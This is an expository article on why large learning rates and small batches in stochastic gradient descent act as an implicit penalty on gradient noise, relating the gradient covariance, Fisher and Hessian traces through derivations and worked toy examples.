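# Large learning rates as an implicit penalty on gradient noise and the Fisher trace

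## Why the learning rate affects what a network learns

A neural network learns through many corrections to its parameters, and the learning rate sets the size of each one. Image classifiers trained with a fairly large learning rate often do better on new images than the same classifiers trained with a small one, even when both fit the training images perfectly. One explanation is that a large learning rate acts like a hidden penalty on differences between the corrections computed from different training examples. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived such a penalty mathematically from the size of the corrections. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, tied a closely related penalty to the instability of early training. Most of the key experiments date from 2020 to 2022,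 and work in 2026 has begun to check parts of the account and to find settings where large learning rates do harm.

### Stochastic gradient descent

A network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which together form one long vector θ. Training needs a set of N labelled examples, say photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions match the labels. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. The training loss is the average over the whole set:

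L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, likens the procedure to searching for the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again.

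Computing the full gradient means going through all N examples for the sake of one move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a minibatch instead, a group of B examples, where B is the batch size. The update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L̂ₖ(θₜ)

Here L̂ₖ is the average loss over minibatch number k, and η is the learning rate. The usual practice is to shuffle the training set, split it into m = N/B minibatches and use each once, which makes one epoch. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 100, an epoch takes 500 updates. Each minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but its error has a variance roughly proportional to 1/B, so smaller batches give noisier steps.

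Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on a separate set of examples not used in training, and it serves as an estimate of performance on new data. Test accuracy falls behind training accuracy when a network overfits, meaning that it lowers the training loss by learning patterns that occur in the training set only by chance. Hanada gives the example of a set of pet photographs that happens to include a few white dogs and no white cats. A network can lower its training loss slightly by learning that white means dog, but it will then misclassify white cats.

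Modern networks have enough parameters to fit even meaningless training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed experimentally that they easily fit randomly assigned labels, although their test performance is then no better than chance. Many settings of θ fit a training set perfectly, and they can differ widely in test accuracy. The training procedure, including the learning rate, determines which of them the network reaches.

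### Gradient flow, the limit of ever smaller steps

Suppose one shrinks η and takes correspondingly more steps. The jagged path of the parameters then approaches a smooth curve, the solution of

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

with time t equal to η multiplied by the number of steps. This is gradient flow. A toy case shows how real training departs from it. Take a single parameter that starts at 1, with loss θ²/2, so that the gradient is θ itself. By time t = 1, gradient flow has brought the parameter down to about 0.368. A hundred steps with η = 0.01 bring it to 0.366, ten steps with η = 0.1 to 0.349, and two steps with η = 0.5 to 0.25. Each step measures the slope at its starting point and keeps to it for the whole step, although the slope is easing all the way down. The larger the step, the larger the error.

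The loss of a large network has a vast number of minima, so a small but consistent error can lead training to a different one. If the loss had only one minimum, the error would be harmless because every route would end there.

Batch size also stops mattering as η approaches zero, because SGD then follows gradient flow on the full training loss. If η is tiny, θ hardly moves during an epoch, so SGD computes all m minibatch gradients at practically the same point, and their sum is nearly m times the full gradient. Smith and colleagues showed in 2021 that when every example appears exactly once per epoch, one epoch of SGD ends where a single full-batch step with learning rate mη would end, apart from terms of order η² and higher. Any influence that η and B have on which solution SGD reaches must therefore come from these higher-order terms, which matter only when the step is finite.

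### The puzzle

The learning rate that gives the best test accuracy is often larger than the one that gives the lowest training loss. In one network that Smith and colleagues measured, it was 16 times the rate that gave the highest training accuracy. So a larger learning rate doesn't help just by training faster and reaching a better fit in the time available.

Smith, Elsen and De (2020) had already shown, in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, that the best learning rates for training loss and test accuracy can diverge as training gets longer. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They kept the batch size at 64, increased the training budget from 50 epochs to 6,400, and at each budget searched for the learning rates that gave the lowest training loss and the highest test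 accuracy. Over this 128-fold increase, the best rate for training loss fell 16-fold, while the best rate for test accuracy only halved. In a version of the network without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside the network), the best rate for test accuracy did not change.

Speed is unlikely to explain this, because a network trained for 6,400 epochs has plenty of time to learn with small steps, and small steps do give it a lower training loss. Convergence theorems don't explain it either, since they bound how quickly the training loss falls. Small steps can even be faster. In an experiment reported in *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training* (2020), training with small steps reached a loss of 3 × 10⁻⁴ twice as fast as training with large ones. People accept slower training with large steps to get better test accuracy.

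Batch size also affects test accuracy. Some researchers had attributed the advantage of small batches to unfair comparisons, in which large batches got fewer updates or a badly tuned learning rate. Smith, Elsen and De therefore gave every batch size the same 9,765 updates and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Increasing the batch size from 2,048 to 16,384 cut the final training loss from 0.058 to 0.019, yet test accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 92.5%. The speed explanation does not easily account for this drop, because the training loss improved. Smaller batches were not always better, since a batch of 256 reached only 93.5%, with a much higher training loss. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), all the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but those trained with a batch of 32 still scored 2.25 percentage points higher on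 the test set than those trained with a batch of 2,048.

Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, found that only a narrow band of initial learning rates, slightly above the threshold at which training stops converging, gave the best results once they had finished training with a small rate or averaged the weights. In *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024), as the learning rate rose, accuracy on held-out images stayed roughly flat up to the stability threshold, improved sharply past it, and eventually fell.

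The timing of large learning rates also matters. Most training schedules begin with a high learning rate and lower it later. When Smith, Elsen and De tuned the initial and final rates separately, the initial rate that gave the best test accuracy was consistently higher than the one that gave the lowest training loss, while the best final rate for test accuracy was consistently lower. The benefit of large learning rates therefore seems to arise early in training, and much of the later research focused on that period.

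### Implicit regularisers and explicit penalties

A regulariser is anything that discourages overfitting. The familiar kind is weight decay, which in its simplest form replaces the training loss with

L(θ) + c‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and c is a positive number that the practitioner picks. The rule that white means dog earns only a tiny reduction in L, because it helps with a handful of photographs, and that reduction may not cover the cost of the larger parameters it needs. Weight decay is an explicit penalty: somebody added the term to the loss on purpose, and can turn it up, down or off.

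An implicit regulariser is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) gave an early sign of one. Its networks kept improving on test data as they grew well past the size needed for zero training error, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. The paper suggested that the optimisation itself might be regularising them.

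One can give this idea a definite form. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, look for a function R(θ) such that the actual updates behave like

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −η ∇(L + R)

although the program only ever asks for L to fall. Whatever part of the movement the slope of L cannot explain, they attribute to R. For linear regression the idea works exactly: halting gradient descent early gives the same answer as solving the problem with a quadratic penalty on the weights, one that fades as training goes on. Their attempt with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, went less well. They fitted a penalty of the weight-decay type to networks trained with dropout on handwritten digits. It explained only a small part of the leftover gradient, and retraining with that penalty in place of dropout did not bring back the original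 test performance. A training procedure can have a preference without any simple formula capturing it, so a claim that large steps amount to some particular penalty needs evidence of its own.

The word "regulariser" can also mislead. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, point out that a bias towards certain solutions does not explain better generalisation until someone shows that those solutions are better. They studied a small linear recurrent network, a model that reads a sequence one item at a time, in a setting where every perfect solution behaves identically on sequences up to the training length. Large learning rates led to solutions that did worse on longer sequences.

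### The thesis and its three claims

Suppose the toy model with a single parameter now has two training examples. Their gradients are 1 and 1 at one value of the parameter, and 11 and −9 at another. The average gradient is 1 in both places, so gradient flow moves the parameter at the same speed in the same direction. But where the gradients are 11 and −9, a step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on the other. The trace of the gradient covariance, written Γ, is the mean squared distance between the per-example gradients and their average. It is 0 at the first value of the parameter and 100 at the second.

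The thesis is that large steps and small batches steer training towards parameters where the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, attribute this to SGD using its minibatches in sequence, so that it computes each minibatch's gradient after the previous one has moved the parameters. Averaged over the order of the minibatches, these small displacements add a push towards places where the minibatch gradients align. The push is weaker with large batches because their gradients are already similar.

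The thesis contains three claims, and any one could be false even if the others are true. The claim that large learning rates lower the Fisher trace concerns only training, so one can test it without a test set, by training the same network at several learning rates and measuring the trace in each run.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, argues informally for something like the claim that a lower trace improves test accuracy. Where the gradients of similar examples reinforce each other, updates favour changes that help many examples at once, and such changes are more likely to help new examples too. Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, first presented in 2018, shows that, to leading order, one step on the whole training set widens the expected gap between test loss and training loss by η times the trace, divided by N. If the gradients did not vary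 between examples, the step would not overfit. The same step lowers the expected test loss by an amount also proportional to η, so at a given trace a large step overfits as much as a small one for each unit of reduction in test loss. On this reasoning, large steps can help only by changing the trace. To test directly whether a lower trace improves test accuracy, one has to hold the learning rate fixed and lower the trace by some other means. Smith and colleagues, whose 2021 derivation supplies the penalty, warn that the penalty may not help for every model and dataset.

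The remaining claim, that the lower trace accounts for the benefit of large steps, is the hardest to establish. The trace must affect test accuracy enough to explain the gap between small and large learning rates, and large rates should lose most of their advantage once an explicit penalty lowers the trace instead. Results on a related quantity, the steepest curvature of the loss, show why this can't be assumed. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), large learning rates led to solutions where this curvature was low at both small and large batch sizes, but the gain in test accuracy faded as the batches grew. Large steps might likewise lower the trace, and a lower trace might help a little, while most of the gain came from something else, such as the order in which a network learns different kinds of pattern, the mechanism proposed in *Towards Explaining the Regularization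 Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*.

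## Gradient covariance, Fisher matrix and Hessian

Smith and colleagues derived a penalty on Γ, the trace of the gradient covariance. Jastrzębski and colleagues built their 2021 experiments around the Fisher trace, and many studies of trained networks report the trace of the Hessian. These three traces are sometimes interchangeable, and papers often treat them that way, but in some cases one is zero while another is not.

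Each number is the trace of a square matrix with one row and one column per parameter, meaning the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries, too many to compute in practice, but one can estimate its trace from gradients.

### Which labels each matrix uses

A classifier turns an input xᵢ into a probability for each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label yᵢ:

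ℓᵢ(θ) = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Write gᵢ for the gradient of ℓᵢ. The gradient covariance matrix and its trace are

K = (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ∇L)(gᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ

Γ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ∇L‖²

because a column vector times its own transpose gives a matrix whose trace is the vector's squared length. K uses the true labels, meaning the ones that come with the training set, mistakes included.

The Fisher information matrix uses other labels. Take a photograph to which the network gives probability 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". One draws a label at random with those odds, whatever the photograph shows, and takes the gradient of the loss for the drawn label. Call this gradient ĝᵢ. Then

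F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ĝᵢ ĝᵢᵀ]

Tr(F) = (1/N) Σᵢ E‖ĝᵢ‖²

where E averages over the draws. The true label never enters, so one could compute Tr(F) on photographs that nobody has labelled.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which again uses the true labels. Each diagonal entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as that parameter moves, so Tr(H) adds up the curvature over all parameters. Tr(H) can be negative where the loss curves downwards, unlike Γ and Tr(F), which are averages of squares. To estimate Tr(H), Jastrzębski and colleagues drew 30 random vectors z with independent standard Gaussian entries and averaged zᵀHz, which equals Tr(H) in expectation. This takes one extra differentiation of the gradient per vector and doesn't require computing the full matrix H.

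A fourth matrix causes much of the confusion. It has the form of the Fisher matrix but uses the true labels:

(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

Machine-learning papers call it the empirical Fisher. Its trace is the mean squared length of the per-example gradients. To relate it to Γ, write each gᵢ as ∇L + (gᵢ − ∇L) and expand the square:

‖gᵢ‖² = ‖∇L‖² + 2∇L·(gᵢ − ∇L) + ‖gᵢ − ∇L‖²

Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when one averages over the training set. This leaves

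(1/N) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = Γ + ‖∇L‖²

In the earlier toy case with gradients of 11 and −9, the mean square is 101, the sum of Γ (100) and the squared average gradient (1). The empirical Fisher trace equals Γ wherever the full gradient is zero.

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of F, because the training labels it uses do not come from the model's own distribution, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. They add that statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning papers simply call the Fisher, so the name alone does not tell a reader which labels were used. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the version with training labels as a much less useful measure of curvature than F.

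In *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) reject the name "empirical Fisher" because the matrix can be far from the Fisher matrix, even with unlimited data. Suppose one estimates the mean of some numbers by minimising the average of ½(x − θ)². The second derivative is 1 for every number x, and the Fisher matrix is also 1. The gradient for x is θ − x, so at the best θ the empirical Fisher is the variance of the numbers, which could be 0.01 or 10,000. Collecting more numbers only makes the estimate of that variance more precise.

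### A classifier with one parameter

A simple classifier has one parameter θ and an input that is always 1. It gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.9 when θ is about 2.2. The gradient of the loss is then p − 1 = −0.1 for an example labelled 1 and p = 0.9 for an example labelled 0. The second derivative is p(1 − p) = 0.09 for either label.

Suppose the training set has nine labels of 1 and one label of 0. The full gradient is (9 × (−0.1) + 0.9)/10 = 0, so training has reached the minimum. The mean squared gradient is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, which is both Γ and the empirical Fisher trace. Labels drawn from the model give a gradient of −0.1 with probability 0.9 and of 0.9 with probability 0.1, so Tr(F) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. All four numbers agree because the predicted probability of 0.9 matches the share of 1s in the data.

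Now keep θ where it is and change the labels.

| Quantity | Labels used | Nine 1s, one 0 | Ten 1s | Ten 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | true | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical Fisher trace | true | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Tr(F) | drawn from the model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tr(H) | true | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If all ten labels are 1, every per-example gradient is −0.1, so Γ is 0 and the empirical Fisher trace of 0.01 equals the squared full gradient. If all ten labels are 0, the model is confidently wrong on every example. Γ is still 0, but the empirical Fisher trace is nine times Tr(F).

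The column with ten 1s is the closest to a modern image classifier, which ends up fitting nearly every training label. As training continues, p climbs towards 1. The empirical Fisher trace is (1 − p)² and Tr(F) is p(1 − p). Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the empirical Fisher trace falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, while Tr(F) falls only about ninefold, to 0.0099.

### From single examples to minibatches

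The size of a minibatch gradient depends on the traces in a simple way. Start with the true labels. Let Xᵢ = gᵢ − ∇L, and pick B different examples at random. The squared length of their average X is 1/B² times a sum of dot products over B² pairs. In B of these pairs an example meets itself, and each such pair contributes Γ on average. The other B(B − 1) pairs join two different examples. Since all the X sum to zero, the dot products of Xᵢ with the other N − 1 vectors add up to −‖Xᵢ‖², so a random pair of different examples contributes −Γ/(N − 1) on average. Putting these together gives the result that Smith and colleagues prove:

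E‖∇L̂ − ∇L‖² = (1/B²) [BΓ − B(B − 1)Γ/(N − 1)] = Γ(N − B)/(B(N − 1))

With minibatches of two from the set of nine 1s and one 0, the formula gives 0.09 × 8/(2 × 9) = 0.04. Of the 45 possible pairs, 36 have an average gradient of −0.1 and nine have 0.4, so the mean square is (36 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.16)/45 = 0.04, which matches the formula. The formula gives zero when the batch is the whole training set. When N is much larger than B, it gives almost exactly Γ/B. With 50,000 images and a batch of 100, the two differ by 0.2%.

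The squared length of the minibatch gradient itself includes the full gradient as well:

E‖∇L̂‖² = ‖∇L‖² + Γ(N − B)/(B(N − 1))

With labels drawn from the model, the full-gradient part drops out. The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their gradients add up to 0, and

E[ĝᵢ] = Σ_c p_c ∇(−log p_c) = −Σ_c ∇p_c = 0

Statisticians call this Bartlett's first identity. In the one-parameter classifier it reads 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The draws for different examples are independent, so the dot product of ĝᵢ and ĝⱼ also averages to zero. Only the B pairs in which an example meets itself are left, and

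E‖(1/B) Σᵢ ĝᵢ‖² = Tr(F)/B

The training set size does not appear here because each cross term is zero on its own. In the example, minibatches of two give 0.045, compared with 0.04 with the true labels.

This identity is useful because ordinary software returns only the average gradient of a minibatch. *Sophia* (2023), which introduced an optimiser for training language models, relies on it for that reason. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a batch split into smaller groups, with one gradient per group. Jastrzębski and colleagues use the minibatch version in their Fisher penalty. They compared this version with Tr(F) in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 at five learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and the two correlated extremely well until the final phase of training.

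The identity still holds late in training, so the gap at the end probably comes from sampling. At p = 0.9, label 0 contributes 90% of the one-parameter classifier's Tr(F), but the model samples it only 10% of the time. At p = 0.99, label 0 contributes 99%, and the model samples it 1% of the time. A few samples will usually miss label 0, which makes the estimate far too low.

Batch normalisation uses averages over the current minibatch, so the prediction for one example depends on the others in the batch. A single example then has no gradient of its own, and the minibatch norm measures something other than the Tr(F) defined above. Jastrzębski and colleagues compute Tr(F) one example at a time, which leaves no batch to average over, so they switched batch normalisation to evaluation mode, in which it uses stored averages. Tr(F) also exploded at initialisation in networks with these layers,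 so they took its maximum only from the end of the first epoch onward.

### When the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian

In the table Tr(H) equals Tr(F) in every column. That is a peculiarity of models whose outputs are linear in their parameters. A deep network computes a raw score f_c for each class c, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores are curved functions of θ, and the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

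H = G + (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c (p_c − [yᵢ = c]) ∇²f_c(xᵢ)

The bracket [yᵢ = c] is 1 if c is the label of example i and 0 otherwise. G, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, contains the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy this curvature does not depend on the label, so G equals F, as the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. The labels affect H only through the residuals p_c − [yᵢ = c], the errors in the predicted probabilities.

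F is therefore close to H when the residual part is small. The residual part is zero if the scores are linear in θ. It is also zero if the labels for each input occur with exactly the probabilities the model predicts, because the residuals then cancel, and in that case the empirical Fisher equals both F and H. It is small if the network fits every example, because the residuals are then tiny. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between H and F by a quantity that shrinks with the residuals and reaches zero for a perfect fit.

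A real classifier satisfies these conditions only approximately. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, note that each training input has one fixed label, so the predictions match the labels only if the network gives that label a probability of exactly 1. Softmax can reach 1 only with infinite weights. In the one-parameter classifier, p = 0.99 already needs θ = 4.6. The bound on the gap between H and F also doesn't guarantee that their ratio approaches 1, because under cross-entropy F itself shrinks towards zero as the fit improves.

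*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argues that the gradient covariance, the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H nearly coincide close to the true parameters. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) treats F and H as equal at any minimum of the loss, to estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) from Fisher samples, which take less compute. But a minimum only guarantees that the average gradient is zero. Individual examples can still have large residuals there, so F and H can differ.

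A falling training loss does not necessarily bring H, F and the empirical Fisher closer together. Thomas and colleagues bound the distances between them by the chi-squared divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data and the model's predictions and divides by the predicted probability. A single example whose label has a predicted probability near zero can make this divergence very large while the average loss stays low.

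### How close the traces are in practice

Thomas and colleagues computed the matrices exactly in small networks. They trained five models, from logistic regression to two small convolutional networks, on three image datasets shrunk to 7 × 7 grey pixels, varying the learning rate, batch size and training-set size. Tr(F) and Tr(H) were very close. The empirical Fisher trace was larger than both, as it is in the one-parameter classifier when the model is confidently wrong. Apart from scale, the three matrices became closely aligned, though at the start of training the Hessian's directions differed from those of the other two. The measurements were taken every 75,000 steps, which is at least 96 epochs, so the agreement mostly concerns networks well past the early period in which large learning rates seem to matter.

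Jastrzębski and colleagues reported in 2021 that Tr(F) and Tr(H) correlate strongly in three larger convolutional networks. Their Tr(F) values were smaller because they computed them from minibatch gradients, as expected from the factor 1/B. This correlation is enough to track the rise and fall of curvature with Tr(F), but it does not show that Tr(F) and Tr(H) are equal.

Early measurements of the gradient covariance K focused on its largest eigenvalue, the noise along the noisiest direction. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. At the start of training, the largest eigenvalue of K was correlated with that of the Hessian H, which is a key assumption in their model of how training becomes unstable. The trace is the sum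 of all the eigenvalues, so it could behave differently from the largest one.

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues tests whether gradient noise is proportional to curvature at the end of training. They trained small fully connected and convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using three, six or ten classes. With cross-entropy the networks reached 100% training accuracy, and with squared error more than 95%. In each network they picked one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights, found its principal directions of curvature, and measured the gradient noise along each. They then fitted

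noise ∝ curvature^γ

If the noise covariance were proportional to the Hessian, γ would be 1. With cross-entropy, the average γ over four runs ranged from 1.08 to 1.51 depending on the dataset, the network and the number of classes. With squared error, it ranged from 0.96 to 1.12. When γ is 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with the Hessians of individual examples. H is the average of these Hessians, while the noise covariance is roughly proportional to the average of their squares. Near a minimum, this restricts the exponent γ to between 1 and 2. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the greatest curvature also tend to align best with the steep directions of the overall loss, and squaring gives those examples extra weight. When they replaced the largest curvature of each such example with the group average,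 the exponent for cross-entropy fell towards 1. No fixed ratio between the Hessian and the noise covariance can hold for every loss, because multiplying the loss by 10 makes the Hessian 10 times larger and the noise covariance 100 times larger.

These exponents describe directions within one layer of one trained network. In a deeper network, γ decreased from the input side to the output side, and the layers together did not follow a single power law. γ also varied with batch size and learning rate, but stayed between 1 and 2. These results don't show how Γ relates to Tr(H) across training runs, which the thesis about learning rates would need.

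The finding is consistent with the close alignment that Thomas and colleagues saw, because they measured alignment by the cosine between matrices, which depends mostly on the largest entries. For example, if the curvatures along two directions are 10 and 1, and the noise scales as curvature to the power 1.4, then the noise is about 25 and 1, and the cosine between the two matrices is still 0.998.

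When the exponent γ is above 1, the Hessian trace does not determine the noise trace. For example, a layer with curvatures of 1 and 1 has the same Hessian trace as a layer with curvatures of 2 and 0, but with γ = 1.5 and a constant of proportionality of 1, their noise traces are 2 and about 2.8.

### Carrying a result from one trace to another

A derivation about Γ predicts what happens to Tr(F) only if the full gradient is small, so that Γ is close to the empirical Fisher trace, and the predicted probabilities are close to the actual label frequencies, so that the empirical Fisher trace is close to Tr(F). Early in training, the full gradient is far from zero. Late in training, when the network gives nearly every true label a probability close to 1, the empirical Fisher trace can be far below Tr(F). If a large learning rate lowers Tr(F), that is consistent with a penalty on Γ but does not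 measure it directly.

Inferring Tr(H) from Tr(F) is safer for image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, where measurements show that the two move together and are nearly equal in small networks. This still requires the residual part of the Hessian to be small, which one has to check for each kind of network and loss. Inferring Γ from Tr(H) needs the most care, because the noise also depends on how the curvature is spread over directions.

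## How a finite step size adds a penalty on gradient noise

Backward error analysis, a standard tool in numerical analysis, finds the slightly different problem that a computed answer solves exactly. James Wilkinson developed it for linear algebra around 1960, and others later applied it to methods that solve differential equations in discrete steps. Gradient descent is such a method, and its finite steps introduce error relative to gradient flow. Here the slightly different problem is gradient flow on a modified loss, and whatever the modified loss adds to the training loss is an implicit regulariser.

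### Gradient descent on the full training set

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, did this for full-batch descent. One step goes from θ₀ to

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀)

and the aim is a flow that starts at θ₀ and arrives at θ₁ after time η. Gradient flow on L misses by an amount of order η², so the flow needs a small correction v, still unknown:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + η v(θ)

To find v, work out where this flow gets to in time η. Its initial velocity is −∇L + ηv. The velocity changes along the way because the gradient changes, and to leading order the acceleration is H∇L, where H is the Hessian. Distance covered is velocity times η plus half the acceleration times η², so

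θ(η) = θ₀ − η∇L + η²(v + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³

The actual step has no η² term. The flow and the step therefore agree up to order η³ if v = −½H∇L. By the chain rule the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, which makes v equal to −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is ordinary gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

We can check this correction on the toy model from earlier, which has loss θ²/2 and starting point 1. Its modified loss is (1 + η/2)θ²/2. With η = 0.1, gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 0.350 at time 1, close to the 0.349 reached by ten steps of gradient descent. Flow on the original loss reaches 0.368. With η = 0.5, the correction is too small, since the modified flow reaches 0.287 and two steps of gradient descent reach 0.25.

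The penalty makes the bowl steeper but leaves its minimum in the same place. Minima stay in place for other losses too, because ‖∇L‖² is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of the modified loss, so in this regime the penalty can change the path that full-batch descent takes but cannot help it escape a local minimum.

### One epoch of SGD

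With minibatches the minima themselves can move. Smith and colleagues take a whole epoch as the unit and compare it with a flow that runs for time mη. Write Hⱼ for the Hessian of the minibatch loss L̂ⱼ. By the time SGD reaches minibatch j, the earlier minibatches have shifted the parameters by about −η times the sum of their gradients. This shift changes the gradient of minibatch j by −ηHⱼ times the same sum. Adding up all m updates gives

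θₘ = θ₀ − mη∇L + η²S + terms of order m³η³

where S is the sum of Hⱼ∇L̂ₖ over all pairs in which minibatch k comes before minibatch j, with everything evaluated at θ₀. The term −mη∇L is the same whatever the order of the minibatches, but S depends on the order.

Now average over all orders. Every order has a reverse, so minibatch k comes before minibatch j in exactly half of them, and the mean of S is half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k. If the pairs with j = k were included too, the sum would factor into ΣHⱼ = mH times Σ∇L̂ₖ = m∇L. Taking them out again leaves

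E[S] = ½(m²H∇L − Σⱼ Hⱼ∇L̂ⱼ)

A flow on the original loss for time mη already contains the part ½m²η²H∇L, which is its own acceleration term. The leftover part, −½η²Σⱼ Hⱼ∇L̂ⱼ, has to come from a correction to the velocity acting for time mη. That correction is −(η/2m)Σⱼ Hⱼ∇L̂ⱼ, which is the same as −(η/4m)Σⱼ ∇‖∇L̂ⱼ‖². After one epoch, then, the mean position of SGD lies within order m³η³ of gradient flow on

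L(θ) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇L̂ₖ(θ)‖²

The penalty comes entirely from the pairs with j = k. In a flow, each minibatch acts in infinitely many tiny portions, and the earlier portions move the parameters to where the later portions' gradients are evaluated. In SGD, each minibatch acts in a single step per epoch, so its update does not affect its own gradient within that epoch. The squared gradient norms compensate for this missing effect.

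Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, avoid averaging over orders by building a modified loss for one particular sequence of minibatches. For two steps, this loss rewards a large dot product between the second minibatch's gradient and the first minibatch's gradient at the starting point. Training can raise this dot product by aligning the two gradients or by making them longer, and a penalty on the norm of the combined gradient counteracts the lengthening. The modified loss accounts for the actual minibatches, but it changes with the starting point of every sequence, so it doesn't describe one fixed preference among solutions.

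### Why the ratio η/B sets the strength

Shuffling assigns examples to minibatches at random, so the earlier formula for the mean squared length of a minibatch gradient applies. The expected modified loss is therefore

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ

and when N is much larger than B the noise term is (η/4B)Γ. When the batch is the whole training set, the noise term is zero and Barrett and Dherin's result is left.

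Each step leaves an error of order η² that a flow must correct for. A unit of time takes 1/η steps, so the correction per unit of time is of order η. The ratio η/B also includes the factor 1/B because averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient noise by B.

At a point where ‖∇L‖² is 1 and Γ is 1,000, a batch of 10 gives Γ/B = 100, so the noise term is a hundred times the full-gradient term. Doubling both η and B then changes the total penalty by only about 1%. With a batch of 10,000, Γ/B is 0.1, so the full-gradient term dominates and the batch size hardly affects the penalty. The small-batch result agrees with the linear scaling rule, the practice of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. The rule should fail for very large batches, where Smith and colleagues expect the best learning rate to stop depending on B.

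*Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies both modified losses to networks trained on graphs, where the loss on one example depends on its neighbours. The derivation still holds because it requires only that the loss is a sum of parts and that the updates follow the gradient.

### Two examples that disagree

A problem with one parameter and two training examples is small enough to check all this by hand. Let the losses be

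ℓ₁(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² and ℓ₂(θ) = (3/2)(θ + 1)²

Example 1 pulls θ towards 1, and example 2 pulls it three times as strongly towards −1. Their gradients are θ − 1 and 3θ + 3. The full gradient is their mean, 2θ + 1, and the training loss is lowest at θ = −0.5. Training starts at θ = 0 with a batch size of 1 and η = 0.1, so an epoch has two steps.

If example 1 comes first, θ goes to 0.1 and then to 0.1 − 0.1 × 3.3 = −0.23. If example 2 comes first, θ goes to −0.3 and then to −0.3 + 0.1 × 1.3 = −0.17. The −mη∇L term from the derivation contributes −0.2 in both cases. The η²S term contributes −0.03 when example 1 comes first and +0.03 when example 2 does, so the two final values average −0.2.

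The modified loss adds (0.1/8)[(θ − 1)² + 9(θ + 1)²] to the original loss. The gradient of the modified loss is 2.25θ + 1.2, which is zero at θ ≈ −0.533. Gradient flow on either loss has to run for time mη = 0.2 to match one epoch of SGD.

| Procedure | After one epoch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with each example once per epoch, mean | −0.200 | −0.541 |
| Flow on the modified loss | −0.193 | −0.533 |
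| Flow on the original loss | −0.165 | −0.500 |

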